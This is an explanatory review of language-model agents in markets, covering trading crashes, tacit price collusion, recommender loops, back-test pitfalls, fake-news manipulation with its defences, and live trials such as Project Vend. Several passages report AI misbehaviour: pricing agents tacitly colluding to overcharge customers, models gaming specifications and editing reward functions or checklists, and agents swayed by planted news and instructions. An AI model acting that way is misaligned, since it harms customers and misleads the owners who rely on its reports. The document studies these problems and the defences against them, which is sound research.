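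Correlation limits how much a crowd can cancel out its members' errors. If N traders have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their average error has the variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As the crowd grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and only the second remains. In this test, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even a very large crowd was only about as good as two independent models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an even stronger case from a prediction market, where ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

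In the last experiment, with three seeds per condition, every trader read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value was 120 and the price 100, a trader who believed the comments would value the asset at about 92 to 96 and sell. Without noise traders, tracking error was five to seven times as high as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 68% of the Gemini model's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price towards the true value, whereas all of their orders did when the comments were neutral.

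The claim in the paper's title therefore holds only under certain conditions. Ross and colleagues write that correlated behaviour need not destabilise a market, and in their simulation it helped as long as the shared information was accurate. The link to better models is weaker, because although Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest tracking error with accurate information, this came from its cautious orders. Ross and colleagues also didn't test whether correlation between different models does harm, since each simulated market contained only one model.

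This harm appears only in the policy regret of the whole group, which compares the actual market with one in which all the traders had followed a different rule. One trader among many hardly moves the price, so that trader's ordinary and policy regret are nearly equal.

Wang and Saxena estimated how many such traders it takes to cause a crash. They first recorded how three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemini-3.5 Flash, traded a single position, then simulated hundreds of agents that decided the same way. All three models sold everything after one fake headline, and 400 such agents crashed the market in every run. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated crash from 9.2%, the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%.

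The trading pause that US exchanges use never started in 300 runs with the headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model removed both effects. The headline crash depends on the agents selling their whole positions at almost the same time, so agents with different models or slower schedules might do less damage.

### Sellers who face each other

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each copy was told to maximise long-run profit. It received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The copies couldn't communicate, and nobody suggested that they cooperate.

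Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices typically ended above the competitive level with both. The prompt that stressed profit brought profits close to the single owner's. The other, which mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales, led to an average price of 1.69.

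Whether holding a high price is a mistake depends on the type of regret. The profits in this table follow from the experiment's demand formula.

| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92, held fixed | 41 |
| 1.66 | 1.55, the rival's best reply | 24 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 |

Ordinary regret holds the rival's price fixed, so by that measure a firm that charges 1.92 loses 7 per round compared with charging 1.66. Policy regret includes the rival's reply, and if the rival replies in its own interest, 1.92 is the better price. Both measures count only the firm's losses and leave out the harm to customers, who pay more. A firm's policy regret can be zero because it overcharges them.

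No-regret algorithms don't guarantee low prices either. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a proof that prices rise above the competitive level when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other roughly optimises against it. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much a seller would have gained by replacing one price with another every time it charged the first. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, explain that in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer, two sellers must end up near the competitive price if their swap regret vanishes, but not necessarily if only their ordinary regret does.

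When firms keep prices high without an agreement, economists usually attribute it to fear of retaliation. To test this explanation, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price rose by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The model's notes therefore affect its prices, but only slightly.

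Actual retaliation was weak. With the prompt that stressed profit, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of only about 0.01 in the next round. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but a response that small would hardly deter a rival. The models may have been slow to change a price that was working, as they were slow to switch planets in the reversal games.

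In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profit, and the average price was 1.79. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but with the prompt about undercutting only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive price. The wording of the prompt therefore affected DeepSeek-V3.1 as well, but the model did not show the same general tendency towards high prices.

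Garra also tested remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices somewhat, but not enough for an owner or regulator to rely on it alone. Charging the firms expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random lowered them further.

In all these simulations, customers follow a fixed demand formula, so they never learn to wait for a sale or leave for good after being overcharged.

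### Whether high prices need a shared model

Real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four firms and four inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model). Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would have charged 2.05. The table shows the firms' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the single owner's profit.

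| Firms in the market | Extra profit collected | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The market with Gemini and Claude collected the most, so high prices don't require a shared model. Across all combinations, mixed markets did not differ significantly from markets with one model. The best-supported effect of mixing is the fall to 2% with one firm of each kind.

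The GPT firms earned less than they would have under competition because they charged too much, so an observer who looked only at profits might mistake their market for a competitive one. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also got stuck, at 3.00, the price every Gemini firm chose in the first round. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round, but none tried it. These firms failed to explore, much like a shop that never shows tea again after one bad result.

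After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini firm, the firm lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude firms did so 18% of the time. When rivals retaliate so rarely, a high-priced firm has policy regret, because it could have undercut them and kept much of the gain. The DeepSeek firms came closer to this strategy. In markets with Gemini, they charged about six cents less and earned more.

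*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences between sellers limit price increases more than others. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with long-term goals raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one copy's goal was only immediate profit, and 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns by trial and error, left prices 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A larger and a smaller language model together still raised prices 21%, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Three identical sellers raised prices by 36% but five by only 3%, so the number of sellers can matter as much as the choice of model.

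The information the model receives also affects the prices it sets. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. When two model-run sellers received the full list of both sellers' past prices and set a new price every round, they kept prices high, and customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade. When each model received only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, customers kept 95%. In further tests with less extreme competition, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the price increase. Changing only the form of the model's answer made no difference.

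Bichler and colleagues also matched the version with summaries against Exp3, UCB and two other learning algorithms. Over 2,000 rounds, it earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit against each of them by undercutting them while they were still exploring. Markets made up only of such learners can take 100,000 to 10 million rounds to settle, so a long-run guarantee is of little use to a seller in a short game. However, this success doesn't give the language model a guarantee. They built a simple algorithm that imitates its pricing, and some sequences of rival prices make that algorithm's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

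Models that set quantities instead of prices can also limit competition. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market between themselves.

### Recommenders that learn from their own influence

A recommender system changes its own future data, because people can choose only from what they see. In the simulation from *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, language models play the users. After each cycle, the simulation adds the users' choices to the data and trains the recommender on them.

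*EchoTrace* (2026) instead starts from real users' recorded choices. In each period, it replaces a fixed share of a user's choices with items that a language-model recommender suggested, then trains the recommender on the mixture. This isolates the effect of a system learning from its own suggestions, but it assumes that users accept the same share of suggestions however bad they are and that bored users never leave.

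Simulated users can react to bad suggestions, but their reactions are only a language model's predictions of what people would do. They may adapt too weakly after a change, as Centaur did in its reversal test. If one model simulates all the users, they may also react more alike than real people do. *EchoTrace* avoids that problem because its users are records of real people, and its loop needs only a single recommender.

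Policy regret is the right measure for both designs, because a different recommendation in the first period would have changed the data in every later period. However, it does not measure harm to users if the reward counts only clicks.

Sellers and creators adapt too. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated video platform in which language models play both the viewers and the creators. A marketplace would need this kind of simulation to study sellers who rewrite their product descriptions whenever the ranking changes. The simulation would need assumptions about how quickly sellers notice a change and what rewriting costs them, since both affect whether the cycle of ranking changes and rewrites ever settles.

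### A model in a loop with its own work

A single model can create a feedback loop by repeatedly revising its own work. *Honesty to Subterfuge* tested this with GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of both, all from 2024. The models tried a task, reflected on the result and tried again, with no change to their weights. This led to specification gaming, in which a model scores well without achieving the task's purpose. In earlier work, models edited their own reward function or altered a checklist to look more successful, but only after training on a series of tasks that could be gamed.

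*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs in which agents based on three frontier models repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a measured score. The researchers held out a set of realistic tasks to check whether the programs had improved. Without such a check, an agent's regret on the measured score could shrink while its true performance got worse, and no one would notice. The comparison assumes that the held-out tasks represent what the owner wants.

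This kind of loop can arise without a second agent or an attacker. If the grocer's model rewrote the tea offer every night to win more acceptances, it might eventually promise free delivery that the shop doesn't provide. Acceptances would rise at first, but the shop would later issue refunds. Policy regret would include those refunds only if the shop subtracted them from the reward.

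## Tests on market data and in live services

Stock market records contain the reactions of real people, which researchers have to assume in a simulation, and they cover several changes of market regime that nobody designed for an experiment. People are also already letting language models trade for them. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that customers of the US broker Robinhood can have AI agents buy and sell stocks for them, and that two other brokers now allow this too.

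Unlike the grocer, a trading agent has full feedback, so it doesn't need to explore. It still faces drift, because what worked last year may fail this year. It also faces manipulation, because some of the news it reads comes from sites where anyone can post.

### Back-tests, paper trading and live trials

A back-test replays past prices and news day by day and records what the agent would have earned. Researchers can repeat it with other models or with altered news. But the agent's orders can't change past prices, so a back-test leaves out feedback loops.

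In paper trading, the agent trades in today's market with imaginary money. It can't know the outcome in advance, but each day happens only once, so nobody can rerun the test with a newer model. Live trials, which use real money or real customers, are rare. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, reviewed how agents place orders and found that most of the evidence comes from back-tests, replays or dry runs.

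Besides the return, these studies usually report the Sharpe ratio and the maximum drawdown. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by how much returns fluctuate, so if two agents have the same average return, the steadier one scores higher. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak.

### How a back-test can flatter an agent

A model's training data may contain the outcomes it is tested on. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 20-day periods of 2022, without giving it any data. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common one. Its ranking of the stocks had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

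Hiding the companies' names helps only partly. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that worked out masked names and dates from small clues, and models that kept using knowledge of later events after being told to ignore it. It also cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the training data. The likely cause is that the agents could no longer rely on memory, but the market may also have changed.

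Matching news to the wrong price can also give a trading rule information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched each headline to the closing price of its calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But companies had published 178 of the headlines after the market closed, so for those the rule traded at prices set before the news came out. When Wang used the publication times and let the rule trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

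Testing too few stocks over too short a time can also mislead. FinMem's developers tested the early trading agent on five stocks over six months and reported a 62% gain on Tesla, while Tesla's shares fell 20%. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran the agent over the same period and got returns of 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o. On Microsoft, the two versions returned −7% and 13%, while holding the shares earned 21%.

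Li and colleagues then built FINSABER, a back-test that covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later left the market. Most of the advantage reported for language models disappeared in this test. The agents were too cautious when the market rose and took heavy losses when it fell. Wang points out that the models' training data included information about those years, which should have helped them and so makes their poor results more convincing.

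Leaving out failed companies would have made the results look better. Wang's benchmark shows by how much. It uses 56 companies that are large today, and nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies those would be. Equal investments in all 56 would have gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gained 17.2%.

### What a rising market hides

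In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) ran five models through 26 fortnightly trading rounds from June 2025 to June 2026. They ran most setups five times. The S&P 500 fund gained 27% over this period and never fell more than 8.9% from a peak.

An experiment with one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removed parts of the agent to measure what each contributed. The full agent had news, economic data, a memory and a step for reflecting on its results, among other parts, and its Sharpe ratio was 2.26. A version without any of these reached 2.52. Repeated runs of the same agent typically differed by about 0.42, so this gap is little evidence that the simpler version is better.

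The stripped-down agent, however, did about half as much analysis as the other version, looked for no new stocks and proposed the largest trades. The agent's returns didn't suffer, because fixed limits outside the language model cut those trades back and prices were rising. Qu and Chen conclude that ranking agents by returns in a rising market rewards recklessness and penalises the caution that would pay off when prices fall.

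Their data can't confirm the second half of that conclusion, since only four or five of the 26 rounds took place under stress. They also credit the fixed limits with keeping the full agent's drawdown to 4.1%, but they never tested the agent with only the limits removed.

A high score can also come from missing data. One setup had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82, far above the others, because it completed only five of its 26 rounds. Qu and Chen followed the back-test with 18 days of paper trading, using six newer models. That was too short to judge returns, but it again showed that the agents' portfolios often didn't follow from their written analysis.

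Wang's benchmark covers most of 2026, when the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%; all of 2022, when it lost 18.6%; and 2020, when it lost a third of its value in 23 trading days and then recovered. Six models made 91 runs. For each run, Wang estimated how much the agent would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, such as buying fast-growing companies. The rest of the return, called alpha, could reflect skill in choosing stocks.

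No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure explained 78% of the return. The agents tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news, but two models that Wang also tested without headlines earned just as much without them. A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent. Luck mattered a great deal, since two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, and the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

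The agents were better at carrying out instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash whenever market indicators looked uncertain or poor, it reduced the share it held in stocks by 30 percentage points on average, and its maximum drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. A program supplied the indicators, so the model didn't have to recognise the change of regime itself.

### When the regime changes

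In *When Valid Signals Fail* (April 2026), Yang used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to score each day's news about a stock on measures such as how positive and how important it was. A separate learning algorithm used these scores to trade 21 stocks. Yang trained the algorithm on data from 2023 and 2024, then tested it on the first half of 2025, when new tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half. The table shows average returns over five runs, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

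| Information used | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | −5.0% (0.01) | 11.3% (0.81) |
| Prices and news scores | −16.4% (−0.41) | 13.0% (1.00) |
| Prices and economic data | −6.2% (−0.01) | 16.0% (1.10) |
| All three | −13.9% (−0.27) | 15.1% (1.04) |

The news scores seem to have hurt performance during the shock and helped slightly during the calm period, but none of the reported differences is statistically significant. In the first half of 2025, the price-only version's returns had a standard deviation of 18 points between runs, which is larger than the 11-point difference between its returns and those of the version with news scores.

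Yang argues that the scores were valid but the trading algorithm couldn't use them once conditions changed. The evidence that the scores were valid is weak. Their strongest correlations with later returns come from 2023 and 2024, the years used for training. Yang chose the wording of the model's instructions using data from January 2025, and when he checked it on data from February 2025, the correlation was slightly negative. The scores may therefore have stopped predicting returns.

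One possible reason is that the same news can point to a rise in share prices under some economic conditions and a fall under others, as *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) notes. Strong employment figures, for instance, may lift shares in a weak economy and depress them when investors fear higher interest rates. Another is that Qwen3's training data may have included what happened in 2023 and 2024. Its scores for those years would then have looked more reliable than they were, and the algorithm would have learned to give them too much weight.

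An agent can also fail to adjust because its instructions keep it doing the same analysis. In *EvolveTrade*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini tools for retrieving prices, searching news and running calculations. They tested it in a month without a clear trend, a month with a sharp fall and recovery, and a month of steady gains. It computed the same five figures on 90% to 100% of days in all three months, and never calculated a standard estimate of how much it could lose on a very bad day, even during the sharp fall. Its instructions had steered it towards those five figures, so the result doesn't prove that the model was unable to choose others.

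Kim and colleagues then had a second copy of the model rewrite the instructions every five trading days, based on recent decisions and results. The table compares returns on 15 large US stocks, averaged over three runs. The model was GPT-5-mini in the first three months and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the last three.

| Month | Market | Fixed instructions | Rewritten instructions | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
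| January 2025 | No clear trend | 3.30% | 5.10% | 2.94% |
| April 2025 | Sharp fall and recovery | −4.71% | −6.60% | −1.15% |
| September 2025 | Rising | 4.86% | 6.84% | 4.34% |
| November 2025 | Falling | −2.24% | −1.07% | 0.01% |
| February 2026 | No clear trend | 2.29% | 2.92% | −1.35% |
| April 2026 | Rising fast | 4.73% | 3.69% | 9.68% |

Rewriting the instructions helped in four months and hurt in the two with the largest market moves. In April 2025, rules learned during the decline may have been out of date by the time prices recovered. This would be stale context stored in the instructions instead of in a list of past results. More frequent rewriting didn't help over the three months with GPT-5-mini, when the average return was 1.78% with a rewrite every five days and 0.16% with one every day, probably because a single day's results are mostly noise. The same tradeoff between outdated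 and noisy information applies to algorithms that reset their memory at fixed intervals.

Another design takes the detection of regimes away from the language model. In *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system, MRC, that trades 13 cryptocurrencies. Three language-model agents study prices, activity on the currencies' networks, and economic news. A formula then calculates a regime score from prices alone:

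regime score = tanh(return over 30 days / standard deviation of daily returns).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 4%, a 30-day gain of 8% gives a score of 0.96, a gain of 2% gives 0.46, and a loss of 8% gives −0.96. The score determines how much influence each agent has and how strongly the system protects against losses. MRC shifts these settings gradually, whereas DAL discards its data and restarts when it detects a change.

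Over 1,037 days from March 2023 to December 2025, MRC gained 440% on average, compared with 280% for holding equal amounts of all 13 currencies and 271% for holding Bitcoin. These figures leave out trading costs, which matter because MRC traded heavily. At 0.1% per trade, its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.51 to 1.23, still slightly above the 1.13 for holding all 13 currencies equally.

The results by regime are less impressive. MRC's average Sharpe ratio was 2.55 in rising markets, 0.63 in falling ones and 0.45 in volatile ones. Bitcoin's was 0.57 in falling markets and 1.11 in volatile ones, so simply holding Bitcoin would have given a better risk-adjusted return in volatile markets. The language model behind the agents, Qwen3-VL, came out in late 2025, and its training data may also include much of the test period.

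Pei and colleagues found that MRC's weighting of agents by past performance also improved results when simple rules replaced the language models. That supports leaving the weighting to an algorithm. But the regime score uses a 30-day window, so it responds slowly to a sudden reversal, as any sliding-window measure does.

### False news

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that US shares lost $136 billion within three minutes.

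To test how language models respond to fabricated news, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and ran it on 15 US stocks, recording about 10,000 decisions across the study. They first recorded the agent's decision given ordinary news, then added a fabricated item and checked whether the decision changed. When they repeated the test 150 times without a fabricated item, the decision never changed, so random variation can't explain the results.

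False news changed 62% of decisions. Planted text containing new instructions for the agent changed only 14%, or 16% without one of the four types of instruction, which could not have worked as intended because the agent had no tools. Developers who test an agent only against planted instructions would therefore miss the larger weakness.

More capable models were only somewhat more robust. On a small selection of the strongest attacks, false or misleading items changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. In another test, false headlines placed among real ones changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from three companies. Labeling the false items in a test can make a model look much safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely ignored the same headlines when they were labeled as adversarial, but changed 46% of its decisions when they were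 not.

These percentages measure how strongly the agent responds to unverified news, but a strong response is right when the news is true. An agent that ignored all news would score zero and be of little use. To judge a defence, an owner also needs to know how often it stops the agent from acting on true news.

Profits are a poor guide to whether manipulation has succeeded, because a manipulated agent can still make money. In a test on six stocks over two months, falsely positive items made the agent buy shares that mostly went up. Its account balances ended $1,309 higher on average for every $10,000 invested, though one stock accounted for much of this. Maximum drawdown rose by 7.9 percentage points.

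Other studies do report losses. Ren and colleagues describe *Adversarial News*, in which tampering with a single day's headlines reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70 points. They also cite an experiment in which 69% of fake items reached an agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on the agent and the test, so Wang and Saxena's 62% is not a general rate.

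### Why a filter is not enough

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter meant to block false news can't work if it looks only at the text. A false report that a company's chief executive has been arrested can match, word for word, the report that would appear if it were true, so the filter would have to treat both the same way.

Suppose an agent receives 100 alarming reports, of which 10 are false but look just like the true ones. A filter that blocks 60% of the false reports will also block about 60% of the true ones, so it stops 6 false reports and about 54 true ones. The lying source in Nik Khah's game posed the same problem.

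The argument is weaker for careless attackers, whose reports may contain errors or an unusual style that a filter can learn to detect. Wang and Saxena didn't test real filters on such reports, but they found that the features that made the agent believe false items are also common in genuine breaking news. A filter that removed items with those features would leave the agent unaware of many real events.

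### Checking the source and limiting the trade

A provenance check verifies where a report came from. Under the strictest version, the agent acts only on claims that the company itself has signed or filed with a regulator. This would stop most invented reports, but real news often breaks before any official filing, so the agent would miss it or react late. Even a signed message can be false, because a signature proves only who sent it. In the grocer's case, checking the sender would expose the email that the coffee roaster sent in the wholesaler's name, but not a lie from the wholesaler.

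Requiring a second source covers some of these gaps. The false report of 2013 came from a genuine Associated Press account, so checking only the account would not have caught it, while a search for confirmation elsewhere would have found none. Wang's benchmark includes a check of this kind, which marks a story as confirmed if it appears in an official filing, in the company's own release or in two independent news outlets. Two outlets that copy the same post are not independent and provide only one piece of evidence.

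Provenance also matters after the decision. An agent may store a false report as a belief and act on it several days later. If the agent keeps the source with each belief and a report later proves false, its owner can find every trade that relied on that report. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

Position limits reduce losses from false news without the agent having to decide whether the news is true. In Wang and Saxena's test, an agent with $20,000 to spend put about $16,000 into a typical trade triggered by false news. If the price then moved 5% against the trade, the agent would lose $800. If a rule limited the trade on each unverified report to 10% of the available money, the agent would trade $2,000 and lose $100. The rule also needs to limit the total traded on unverified reports, because eight false reports could otherwise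 lead the agent to trade $16,000.

The limit reduces gains from true reports by the same proportion, so it protects an account against ruin but doesn't make unverified news more profitable. Adding a provenance check helps more because the agent can then make larger trades on confirmed reports. Wang and Saxena propose this combination but have not tested it.

*TradeTrap* (2025) provides some evidence for limiting position size. In a test that lasted about a month, one agent earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when false news was added. At times it held more than three quarters of its money in a single position. A second agent, which never held more than about 19% in one position, earned 5.83% under the same attack, close to its return without false news. The false news still influenced its decisions, so its stable return came from its structure and not from recognising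 lies. The two agents also differed in other ways, so the test cannot show how much the limit contributed.

Wang and Saxena also tested a defence that divides the work among several agents. On eight stocks, false or misleading items changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. When three analysts reported to a fourth agent that combined their views for the trader, the rate fell to 9%. When the analysts debated with each other instead, the rate was 74%, because the debate led them to agree on the false story.

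The arrangement with the lower rate looks promising, but the test didn't show how it would react to important, true news. In the ordinary case, it traded only one of the eight stocks, as the single agent did. A system that rarely acts on dramatic news will resist false reports, but it may also hold a stock through a real collapse.

### Two live trials

In October 2025 the company Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. All six received the same market figures and instructions. After a little over two weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had lost between about 30% and 63%.

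The contest showed that models can quickly lose most of an account when they trade with borrowed money and pay real fees. It is very weak evidence of which model trades best, because each model traded only once, over one short period. DeepSeek had more than doubled its money before losing nearly all of the gain, so the ranking would have been different if the contest had ended a week earlier. The models read no news, so the contest didn't test how they handle false reports.

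Anthropic's Project Vend is closer to the grocer's problem. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Customers persuaded the model to give them discount codes, and it gave some goods away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff. The model then announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

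These customers made real requests and did not have to falsify any sales records, so their bargaining would count as zero manipulation under a corruption budget. Customers who saw that bargaining worked also had a reason to bargain again, creating a feedback loop that no back-test could reproduce.

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and another agent acting as manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shopkeeper follow a fixed procedure, checking prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

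The results from one shop show that customers can talk a model into losing money, but not how often this would happen elsewhere, particularly as Anthropic's employees knew about the experiment and some enjoyed testing its limits. It is also unclear what reduced the discounts, because the models, the tools and the management all changed between the two phases. To find out, Anthropic would have to run similar shops at the same time and give only some of them the manager or the fixed procedure.
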